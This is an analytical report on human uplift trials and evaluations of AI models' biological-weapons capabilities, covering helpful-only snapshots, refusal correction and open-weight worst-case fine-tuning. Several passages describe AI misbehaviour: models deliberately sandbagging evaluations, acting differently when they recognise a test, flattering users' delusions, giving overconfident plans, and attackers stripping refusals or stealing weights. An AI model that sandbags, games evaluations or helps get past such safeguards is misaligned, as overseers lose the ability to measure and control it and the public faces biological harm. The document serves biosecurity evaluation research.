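Hong and colleagues give several reasons not to read the trial as a worst case. Newer models make fewer errors with sequences, and people are getting better at using them. Someone might also build software that uses a model to guide a novice through the work. On the other hand, the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they let participants attempt the tasks separately. Someone acting alone would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, then make the steps work in order. The trial's absolute success rates may therefore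 be higher than such a person would achieve, even if the measured benefit from AI is too low.

### Benchmark questions with the safeguards on

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with models from the same period. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models, ran the trial with SecureBio. Biology novices were given questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and some had up to 13 hours for a single task. The control group could use the internet but not AI. The rest could use the internet and commercial models with their safeguards on, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants reached most of these models through a shared tool, so refusal training applied, but the system prompts of the companies' own apps probably didn't.

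Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the 22.2% that experts scored without AI. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts.

The abstract describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold, from 5% to 17%. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they rose from 5/95 (0.053) to 17/83 (0.205), or about 3.9-fold. The gap between 3.9 and 4.16 is probably due to rounding in the 5% and 17%. An odds ratio is fairly close to the ratio of accuracies when correct answers are rare, but the two diverge as correct answers become more common. For example, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 80% is a 1.6-fold increase but has an odds ratio of 4.

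The scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and similar benchmarks also come from only ten of the 57 participants. The other 47 worked on the long coding and virology design tasks, typically one task each. The ten, whose backgrounds included English literature, film and psychology, answered the questions from all six remaining benchmarks, alternating between having AI and not having it. Alternating helps stop differences in ability from distorting the comparison, but the sample is still small. Some of the 57 participants had experience testing or prompting AI models, which most people new to biology would lack.

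Zhang and colleagues also tested the models without human help, and the models often beat the assisted novices. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. One explanation is that the novices didn't trust good answers enough. Many checked what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when two models disagreed. A novice can do about as well as the model on a multiple-choice benchmark by copying its answers, but there is no equivalent shortcut for keeping cells alive.

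#### What the safeguards did in this trial

Refusals can't explain a large gain. If they had any effect, they made it smaller.

Refusals may explain why AI didn't help on one benchmark, the only one where it didn't. On Long-Form Virology, a multi-step design exercise, novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models on this exercise without human users, two refused most or all of the prompts. The researchers counted those refusals as zeros, so the models' average score is a poor measure of their ability.

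But the result among the novices has a simpler explanation. The researchers gave everyone the published paper the exercise was based on, which removed most of the searching that AI might have sped up. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants, though this affected both groups. Without a count of how often participants ran into refusals, nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

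The most quoted finding about safeguards is that 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" obtaining sensitive information. The wording in the body of the paper is that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. The figure comes from written reflections that participants submitted after each task, which an AI system then coded. The suggested questions covered what had been frustrating or unhelpful about the models, but not refusals specifically. A participant who met refusals but didn't mention them would count towards the 89.6%, as would one whose questions were too innocuous to trigger a safeguard.

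The coding may also be unreliable. The same analysis recorded "LLM refusal" for 24.7% of participants with AI and 22.1% of those without it, who had no model to refuse them. A few participants in the group without AI may have been recalling earlier tasks done with AI, but the similar rates suggest that the label covered something other than refusals. The unit of counting is also unclear. All the percentages for the AI group correspond to whole numbers out of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so some people were probably counted more than once.

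Accuracy would probably not have risen as much as it did if the safeguards had been a serious obstacle. But the 89.6% figure is not a test of the safeguards, which would have to record each request and whether the model answered it, as BioTIER does.

### Written plans with the safeguards removed

The clearest examples of trials without refusals come from Anthropic. The July 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, covered seven companies and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, which had tested Claude Opus 4.

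For that trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
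| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would increase it significantly. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 is below both thresholds, but the margins of error are wide. If the control group's true score were at the top of its margin and the Opus 4 group's at the bottom, the ratio would be 50/38, or 1.3. In the opposite case it would be 76/12, or 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but a trial of this size could not show confidently which side of either threshold the model was on. Anthropic said the result was close enough to its threshold that it could not rule out the higher level of risk, and released Opus 4 with stronger protections.

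The company's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was impossible to reach, because the control group scored 25% and the other group would have needed 105%. The fivefold ratio that Ho and Berg criticised also required a score above 100%.

Even with the safeguards removed, every participant's plan had at least one critical failure. Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model, so the 42% figure may be too low for Sonnet 4, though not because of refusals.

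#### The Mythos Preview trials

In April 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 hours of working time. The marking scheme included 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would have stopped the whole procedure from working.

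Protocols written by twelve people working with a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol from each model's group had two critical failures. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 as its threshold for a notable capability, and it cautions that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

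Refusals cannot plausibly explain the shortfall, because the version was helpful-only, although such versions can have other weaknesses. Refusals could still affect the comparison between models. Anthropic labels the Mythos Preview groups as helpful-only, but not the Opus 4.6 group. If Opus 4.6 kept its refusal training, some of the 2.3-failure gap might come from refusals rather than lower ability. The difference may just be inconsistent labelling, since Anthropic generally uses helpful-only models in these trials when it has them.

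An earlier trial also suggests that gaps of this size are hard to interpret. People using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the 6.6 for those using its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had the same 16 hours but could spread them over four days instead of three. Differences in the conditions or the people seem more likely to explain the gap than Opus 4.6 being worse at biology.

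Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol five times by itself, using software tools. Those attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols the biologists wrote with the model's help. As in Zhang and colleagues' trial, the participants seem to have added little to what the model could write alone, though here they had years of training.

In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack. Expert graders found no plan that the model had strongly improved and that was also likely to succeed, and they rated the overall results as similar to those for earlier models. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no group working without the model, so the amount of uplift was the graders'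 estimate.

### Why the results differ

If safeguards were the main influence on these results, the trials with the fewest safeguards should have found the largest benefits.

| Trial | Version | People and task | Result with AI | Could safeguards explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Models that refused some requests | Research teams planning on paper | No measurable change | In part |
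| OpenAI, experts | GPT-4 with limited safeguards | Biologists planning on paper | 0.88 points higher out of 10, not significant | Unlikely |
| OpenAI, students | Apparently the ordinary GPT-4 | Students planning on paper | 0.25 points higher out of 10, not significant | Possibly |
| Hong and colleagues | Classifiers off | Novices in a laboratory | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without | Unlikely |
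| Zhang and colleagues | Commercial models, safeguards on | Novices answering questions and coding | Over 17% accuracy, against about 5% | No, but they may have reduced the gain |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Safeguards removed | Recruited participants writing a plan | 63% of marks, against 25% | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Helpful-only, earlier snapshot | Biologists writing a protocol | 4.3 critical failures, significantly better than control | No |

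The experts in OpenAI's trial had a version with few safeguards and gained little, while the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial had commercial models with safeguards and gained a great deal.

The comparison between Hong and colleagues' trial and Zhang and colleagues' is the most useful, because both studied novices and many of the models were the same. The people with *more* safeguards in their way showed the larger benefit. Safeguards can't have caused that, so the explanation must lie in the other differences between the trials. Zhang and colleagues asked for answers, which is what a language model produces. Hong and colleagues asked for living cells and correct DNA, and counted a participant as successful only after three difficult tasks. Their participants were mostly students with a short training course in AI, whereas some of Zhang and colleagues' had worked with language models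 before. (Whether novices are the right people to study at all is a separate argument.)

The results track the model's age and the task's setting more closely than whether the model was safeguarded or helpful-only. On written tasks, people gained little from the models of 2023 and early 2024 and much more from those of 2025 and 2026. In the laboratory, the benefit from mid-2025 models was small or uncertain. Age and setting are a plausible explanation, but the trials are too few and differ in too many ways to confirm it.

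The figures also measure different things. The 5.2% is a share of people who finished, the 17% is a share of questions answered correctly, and the 63% is a share of marks on a rubric. In the trial where marks rose from 25% to 63%, no participant wrote a plan free of critical failures, with or without the model, so the increase doesn't mean that 2.5 times as many people could make a weapon. The uplift estimates of 1.42, 2.53 and 4.16 aren't directly comparable either, because the first is an estimated ratio of success rates, the second is a ratio of average marks, and the third is an odds ratio.

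None of these trials isolated the effect of safeguards. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to a refusing version or a helpful-only version of the same model snapshot, and give everyone the same task. OpenAI used two versions in one study but gave them to different kinds of people.

### Trials and release dates

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to a researcher who helped run it and wrote up its lessons for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release, which is too short for an eight-week trial. Participants did not all use the same models throughout, because Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, shortly before the work ended on 22 August.

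Setting up the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR says money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a study, since some leading biology benchmarks have cost similar amounts.

METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check what the benchmarks mean. The Active Site result, for instance, applies to a generation of models whose top scorer got about 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test. It gives some idea of how little a model with that score helped novices in the laboratory. It doesn't show how much a model that scores 58% would help, so applying the 2025 result to the models of late 2026 is a guess.

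That guess could be too low even for the models that Hong and colleagues tested. METR points out that a trial measures participants' skill in using the model as well as the model's ability, and that people may take months to learn what a new model is good for. Other developers also need time to build tools around it. METR still considers the result a good reason to lower earlier estimates of the risk. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed before the trial expected 27.0% of the AI group and 12.0% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Several people lowered their estimates after seeing the result.

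Running trials after release, as METR suggests, works only if the developer can still act on the results. If a trial reveals a problem with a closed model six months after launch, the company can tighten its filters that week, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

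## How closely a helpful-only model shows what the model can do

Anthropic kept refusals out of its Mythos Preview trials by giving participants a helpful-only model. It released a different model, so the trial results are a good guide to the released one only if the two models are alike.

### What a model can do and what it will do

When a model refuses a harmful request, the refusal doesn't show whether the model could have carried it out. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running campaigns to manipulate public opinion, and the fully trained model kept refusing. The helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed to run such a campaign by itself, so someone who got past the refusals would still have had to do much of the work.

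Developers usually train a chat model in stages, first to predict text from a huge collection of documents, then to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, which normally includes declining harmful requests. A developer can make a helpful-only version by leaving out the refusal training, or by training a finished model further until it stops refusing. Anthropic has not published how it makes its helpful-only models.

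A model may refuse some requests even if it was never specifically trained to refuse. In 2026, researchers studying helpful-only models took several open models that had been through only the first stage of training and taught them to follow instructions using only harmless maths problems. Some of these models still often refused harmful requests, presumably because their earlier training data contained many examples of AI systems refusing.

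### Anthropic's choice of snapshot

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots, both helpful-only and ordinary, and published the highest score on each test to estimate the most the model could do. Red teaming and human trials take longer, so for those it used one earlier helpful-only snapshot. It first compared snapshots on the automated tests and concluded that the chosen one was about as capable as the released model in the areas that matter for risk.

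Anthropic followed a different procedure for Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026 along with its public counterpart, Fable 5. It used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for the automated tests on known weapons as well as for the red teaming and human trials. Anthropic says in a footnote that it did not directly compare this snapshot with the final model, but expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than the measurements Anthropic had for Mythos Preview.

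| Model | Automated tests on known weapons | Red teaming and human trials | Evidence that the snapshot matched the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Highest score from several snapshots and variants | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Comparison on automated tests |
| Mythos 5 | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Anthropic's expectation, with no direct comparison |
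| Mythos 5.1 | Several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot | Generally an earlier helpful-only snapshot | Anthropic's description of it as representative |

The change of procedure complicates comparisons between the models. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, down from 0.81 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the drop to Mythos 5's shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earn marks. That's plausible, but Mythos Preview's score was the best from several versions, while Mythos 5's came from only one, which may explain some of the drop.

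Anthropic didn't need a helpful-only model to test tasks that no model has reason to refuse. In one exercise, pairs of biologists and AI specialists used the final Mythos 5 to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outscored all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Anthropic treated this as its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might replace rare expertise. In a similar exercise for Mythos 5.1, the specialists scored slightly higher, so the first result may have depended partly on who was on each team.

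Harmless tasks of this kind avoid the doubts about snapshots and leftover refusals, but they require an extra inference, from a model's ability to help protect a crop to its ability to help make a weapon.

### Correcting the score instead of changing the model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted in the commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, explains that OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dual-use requests or to give only a safe version of the answer. As a result, "evaluation scores can underestimate their underlying capabilities", and OpenAI adjusts some scores to account for this. At least some of the scores therefore probably come from a version with refusal training, because scores from a model that never refuses would not need this adjustment.

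GPT-6 Astra made no large gains overall on the biology benchmarks over Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The commentator suspects that the few big jumps are artefacts of the correction for refusals. This is possible, because a corrected score can rise when the model refuses a different set of questions, even if it knows no more biology than before.

So a biology score for GPT-6 Astra and one for Mythos 5.1 may not be comparable even on the same test. OpenAI's could be an ordinary model's score with a correction, and Anthropic's could come from a different snapshot with different training. Readers often can't find out how a score was produced. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports against a reporting framework called STREAM and found that all of them were weak on detailed lists of elicitation conditions.

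### Reasons the estimate may be too high

Taking the highest of several scores exaggerates ability even if each score is fair. Suppose four versions of a model are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The highest score will be about two points too high on average. Erring high is sensible when deciding whether a model is safe to release, but it makes models harder to compare. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic reported 57% for Mythos Preview under the best-of-several rule and 56% for Mythos 5 without it, and a two-point bias would be enough to reverse the order.

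Anthropic also picked the highest score separately for each test. If one snapshot was best at virology questions and another at planning, the published results are better overall than any single snapshot's.

Anthropic's testers also know how to get good work out of a model, and most people with the same model would do worse. Anthropic writes in its assessment of Mythos 5 that getting the best scientific performance still takes substantial expertise in language models as well as the science, and that performance drops quickly when the user steers the model badly.

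Flattery is another possible source of exaggeration. The 2026 researchers tested five existing helpful-only models, three of them versions of Claude, and found that most agreed with users who expressed delusions. Training a model not to refuse had apparently also made it less likely to disagree. A model that approves of every idea can make its user's plan worse while making the user think better of it. This matters when participants rate their own results, as some of Anthropic's expert red teamers did when they judged the feasibility of scenarios they had developed with Mythos 5. Independent graders are a good defence against this, and Anthropic used them in its human trials.

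### Reasons the estimate may be too low

An earlier snapshot has had less training, so it may lack skills the released model learned later. Anthropic could check for this by giving both models harmless biology tasks that neither would refuse. But that wouldn't detect a weakness confined to dangerous topics, where the model might still be hesitant despite its helpful-only training.

#### Leftover refusals

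In the 2026 study, the helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, to a lesser extent, Opus 4.5 still refused a number of harmful requests. The Sonnet version also often expressed regret after giving a harmful answer if the user asked about it.

A model that stops refusing may still not give its best answer. In one test, researchers asked models about topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. An ordinary Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 21% of the questions and gave the Party's line on another 72.5%. A version altered to remove its refusals refused none, but gave the Party's line on 96.5%. Counting only refusals would have made the alteration look completely successful. Similarly, a model that no longer refuses biology questions could give vague or watered-down answers instead.

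To look for this in Mythos 5, Anthropic sampled 2,440 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities, including 1,700 from the helpful-only model working on biology. Mythos Preview graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusing, holding back or considering either. A researcher then read the nine transcripts that scored above a low threshold.

In one of the nine, which had nothing to do with biology, the final model declined to use a trick that would have unfairly improved its score on a programming task. The other eight came from the helpful-only model. In six, it considered refusing but then made a proper attempt. In the other two, it was asked to design DNA sequences that would get past DNA suppliers' safety screening, and it decided not to try too hard to evade the screening. Anthropic isn't sure this made the answers worse, because models make similar compromises on this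 task for ordinary technical reasons.

Eight transcripts out of 1,700 is about 0.5%. Even if all eight scored zero and would otherwise have earned full marks, the average would have fallen by less than half a percentage point, so visible hesitation can't have changed the overall results much. It may have mattered more on the DNA screening test, where Anthropic saw more of it. Anthropic has since decided to retire that test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

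Anthropic gives several reasons for thinking the effect was small. One is that the hesitation rarely seemed to change the work. Another is that the model tended to point out the weaknesses in its own answers, so a human expert would have noticed them and pushed for more. This second reason is a good one for red teaming, but it doesn't apply to the automated tests, which involve no expert.

Similar checks on two other models found even less. Anthropic examined 597 biology transcripts from the helpful-only Mythos Preview, and none passed the threshold. It also found none that suggested holding back among 500 from the helpful-only Mythos 5.1, though one answer broke down into gibberish. These samples are fairly small for such rare behaviour. If Mythos 5.1 hesitated as often as Mythos 5 did, a sample of 500 would contain no examples about one time in ten.

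#### Deliberate underperformance

A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, for instance to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring. Anthropic found no concerning cases in the final Mythos 5, but its method relies on the model writing something suspicious in its reasoning or answer. The method would probably miss a model that gave a slightly worse answer without writing anything suspicious. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, so a clean result for that model is slightly weaker evidence that it isn't sandbagging.

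The 2026 study found that helpful-only training can make sandbagging more common. The researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5, which often recognised the situation as a test and ignored the incentive to score low. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as often as their ordinary counterparts, or less often. The researchers also trained their own helpful-only models and fixed several of the usual faults, but some of these models sandbagged more.

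This result shows that a helpful-only model can differ from the original in more than its willingness to answer. It doesn't mean that Anthropic's biology scores are wrong, because biology tests don't normally include an incentive to fail.

A model can also score higher when it recognizes that it is being tested. In one transcript, the helpful-only Mythos 5 justified helping partly on the grounds that it was probably in a safety evaluation. It might have helped less if it had believed the user was a real attacker.

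#### Poor calibration

Red teamers found Mythos 5.1 poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence didn't match how likely it was to be right. It offered optimistic plans, told them that real obstacles wouldn't be a problem, and supplied figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the ordinary model but thinks they may be worse in the helpful-only version.

People who knew enough to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others kept them in their work. If the helpful-only version is more overconfident, a trial that uses it will probably underestimate what novices, and to a lesser extent experts, could do with the ordinary model without its safeguards.

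Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 modestly more capable than Mythos 5, but biology red teamers who had tried both rated the newer one the same or lower. The newer helpful-only version may have matched its original's abilities less closely than the older one did. With so few experts, the result could also be noise.

### Who could actually get such a model

No ordinary user has a helpful-only Claude, so these results are too high as a measure of what the public can do today, possibly by a lot.

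Anthropic tests such a model anyway because safeguards can fail. Someone may find a prompt that gets past them, or an attacker may steal the weights. Theft is the more complete failure because it leaves only one safeguard, the refusal training in the weights, which a thief with enough skill could undo. A helpful-only model is the closest thing Anthropic can test to the model the thief would then have.

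In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that a highly skilled state with ample resources could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards if it tried hard enough, for instance by stealing the weights. It adds that it doesn't believe such states are prioritising this, or that the risk is higher than for other models on the market. The point about states' priorities is reassuring only as long as it stays true, and the comparison with other models would hold even if every company's security were poor.

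The theft argument supports only some uses of helpful-only results. A state that can break into a leading AI company can also hire biologists, so the relevant evidence is what experts achieve with the model. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a new weapon and materially improve its chances of success. Trials with novices provide little evidence about what such a state could do with the model. A novice would benefit from the theft only if the thief published the weights or shared access to them.

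For someone using the public product, what matters is the chance of getting past the safeguards. Call that chance *q*. If a share *H* of people succeed at a task with the helpful-only model, and a share *D* succeed with the deployed product, the overall success rate is

*qH* + (1 − *q*)*D*

Suppose *H* is 20%, *D* is 5%, and one person in twenty gets past the safeguards. The overall rate is then 5.75%, much closer to the product's rate than to the helpful-only model's. For a state that has stolen the weights and removed the refusals, *q* is 1 and the rate is 20%. The formula assumes that people who get past the safeguards are no better at biology than those who don't. They are probably more capable and more persistent, so the true rate would be somewhat higher.

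### Reading a low score and a high score

A low helpful-only score is more useful than a high one. If a model does badly on a dangerous task with good tools, skilled testers and no refusals, the public product should do badly too, since safeguards can only take ability away from the user. But this holds only if the test doesn't underestimate the model by much. A reader should look for a comparison between the snapshot and the final model, a count of leftover refusals, and some sign that the testers tried hard to get good results. Without those, a low score might only mean that the company tested a poor copy of the model. A low score also goes out of date as people build better tools around the model.

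A high score shows that the ability to do the tested task is probably in the weights, but not whether the task is a good measure of real-world ability. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive. The test seemed to have become too easy to tell strong models apart, and the people being manipulated were simulated.

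If the test is good, a high score is a reason to worry about how well the company guards the weights and how easily people can get past the filters. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the company can no longer guard them.

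## Testing open-weight models as their users could change them

A company that tests a closed model without its safeguards learns what could happen if those safeguards failed. With an open-weight model, the same test shows what some people will be able to use soon after release, because users can choose not to run classifiers, nobody checks accounts, and anyone with enough technical skill can undo the refusal training.

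An open-weight release is also permanent. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company could neither add safeguards to the two models nor withdraw access after releasing them in August 2025. Any test that might change the decision to release a model therefore has to be done before the release.

OpenAI's own results show that testing the released version can be misleading. On a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, gpt-oss-120b scored about zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

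### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI produced the second score. The researchers wanted to know how capable a malicious user could make gpt-oss-120b, and whether it would then be more dangerous than models people could already use. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then altered the model as that attacker might, producing two versions that OpenAI did not release. One no longer refused requests, and the other also had extra training in biology and in using a web browser.

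Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, OpenAI's closed model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3, it should be below that level too. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

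| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | Lower | Above the baseline of about 20% |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | One point higher | Above a strong individual (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) |
| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Below a strong individual (36.4%) |

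SecureBio ran four more question-and-answer tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. On average, the altered gpt-oss model scored about the same as o3 on these. In its wider assessment, which also included design tasks and manual red teaming, SecureBio rated the altered model below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. An attacker with much less than a million dollars might therefore achieve most of the improvement in OpenAI's worst case.

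The altered model was generally slightly more capable than the other open-weight models. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before its extra training. Wallace and colleagues didn't train the rival models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, but it also means the study provides no worst-case estimate for DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen.

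#### What the study could not show

Nobody used the altered model in a laboratory or in a human trial. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in making a weapon, so they can't show how many people would succeed with the model's help.

OpenAI's attempt may also have fallen short of the real worst case. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was limited and their software tools were fairly basic. They also didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed before the original training. Outsiders can also keep working on the same weights for years, with tools that didn't exist in 2025.

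The comparison with o3 has weaknesses too. The altered gpt-oss performed below o3, but o3 was no longer at the frontier. In July 2025, shortly before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. OpenAI had also judged o3 safe enough largely from the same kinds of test.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It rejected a recommendation that has since become more important, which was to test how much an open model would help someone who uses closed models and turns to the open one only for questions the closed ones refuse.

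Suppose a closed model refuses 40% of a test and gets 60% of the rest right, for a raw score of 36%. If an open model then answers the refused questions and gets half of them right, the combined score rises to 56%. The open model could add those 20 points even if it were worse than the closed model at every kind of question. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused on these tests, apart from the long questions about threats. That answer was reasonable in 2025, but it would be a poor one for a product like Fable 5, whose classifier blocks virology altogether.

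### Which open models have passed o3?

By the time OpenAI published its results, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were already competitive with the altered gpt-oss. Several newer open models have probably passed o3 as well, at least on written tests. The best evidence comes from Reflection AI, which compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models in November 2026.

| Model | Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only |
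|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% |
| Inkling 1T | 55.5% |
| Beam | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.5% |

The score of 43.8% for o3 came from the original test, which included questions with images. Reflection AI used the 107 text questions in a revised version, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The revised questions don't seem much easier, since human experts scored 21.1% on them and 22.1% on the original test. But with only 107 questions, each score has a margin of about nine points either way, so the order of the models in the table means very little. GLM-5.2 and Inkling 1T have still probably passed o3 on this kind of question, while the evidence that the others have is weaker.

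The World Class Biology results suggest the same thing. Kimi K3 scored 47.9%, almost exactly the raw score of GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model than o3. However, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, and the graders were different. Reflection AI used a jury of three open models, all versions of models in the comparison.

All of these scores are for models as released. If further training helped them as much as it helped gpt-oss, their worst-case scores would be higher. Developers of the strongest open models can therefore no longer argue, as OpenAI did in 2025, that their models are no better than o3 and that o3 was safe enough.

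### What developers published in 2026

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral and Amazon do not appear to have published biological risk evaluations of their 2026 open-weight models, whether as released or after further training.

| Developer | Its own biology evaluation | Biology results from others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (gpt-oss, 2025) | Released and altered versions | SecureBio, on the altered version |
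| Reflection AI (Beam) | Released version, plus a pre-launch snapshot in a small human trial | Outside specialists helped write the trial's marking scheme |
| Moonshot (Kimi K3) | None apparent | Reflection AI, as released |
| DeepSeek (V4 Pro) | None apparent | Reflection AI, as released |
| Z.ai (GLM-5.2) | None apparent | Reflection AI, as released |
| Mistral | None apparent | None apparent |
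| Amazon | None apparent | None apparent |

For three of these companies, much of the public evidence comes from a competitor. Reflection AI had a reason to want its rivals' models to score well, because it was arguing that Beam added little to what they already offered. There's no obvious sign that this affected the scores. Beam came first on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, with 61%, though the top five models were within a point of each other.

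The British and American government institutes assessed Kimi K3's hacking abilities in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but they do not appear to have published an equivalent for biology.

#### Refusals by open models

Researchers know more about whether open-weight models refuse. SecureBio tested 52 models with BioTIER and found that even the best open-weight model refused less than half of the dangerous prompts. The models with the strongest refusals were all closed.

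Reflection AI's later tests found higher refusal rates for Muse Glimmer (77.1%), Beam (64.6%) and gpt-oss-120b (61.3%). None of the other ten models exceeded 35.9%. SecureBio's tests didn't include Beam because it came out after them. But gpt-oss-120b had been public for nearly a year, so either SecureBio left it out or the two groups ran the test differently. Reflection AI used each model's highest reasoning setting, which may have affected its results.

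The disagreement matters less for open-weight models than it would for closed ones. A high refusal rate may deter casual users, but it is almost no guide to what a determined user could get. Beam, for example, refuses more than most open models and also has one of the best scores on dangerous pathogens. Removing its refusals could change what users get from it more than it would for a model that already answers nearly everything.

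#### The Beam evaluation

Reflection AI's assessment of biological weapons risk did not include a version of Beam that the company had trained to stop refusing. The company rated the risk "Limited", partly because of a trial in which 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic influenza virus. Ten used only Beam and ten used only Kimi K3.

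The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi group scored zero. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant, but concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift.

The trial can't support that conclusion. It had no group without AI, so it didn't measure uplift. Reflection AI also doesn't report how often the models refused. A participant could have scored zero because the model kept refusing or because it tried to help and got everything wrong. Only the second reason would be reassuring about an altered Beam.

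Another result suggests that further training might bring out more ability. Beam averaged 27.9% on a computer-based task that involved getting past DNA suppliers' screening, but scored 51.6% when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each target. Beam could sometimes do the task fairly well, and training can often make an inconsistent skill more reliable.

### Removing knowledge before training

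Filtering training data is the safeguard that developers hope will still work after they release a model's weights. They remove dangerous material from the data so that the model never learns it. Someone who then removes the model's refusals gets a model that complies with dangerous requests but lacks the knowledge to fulfill them.

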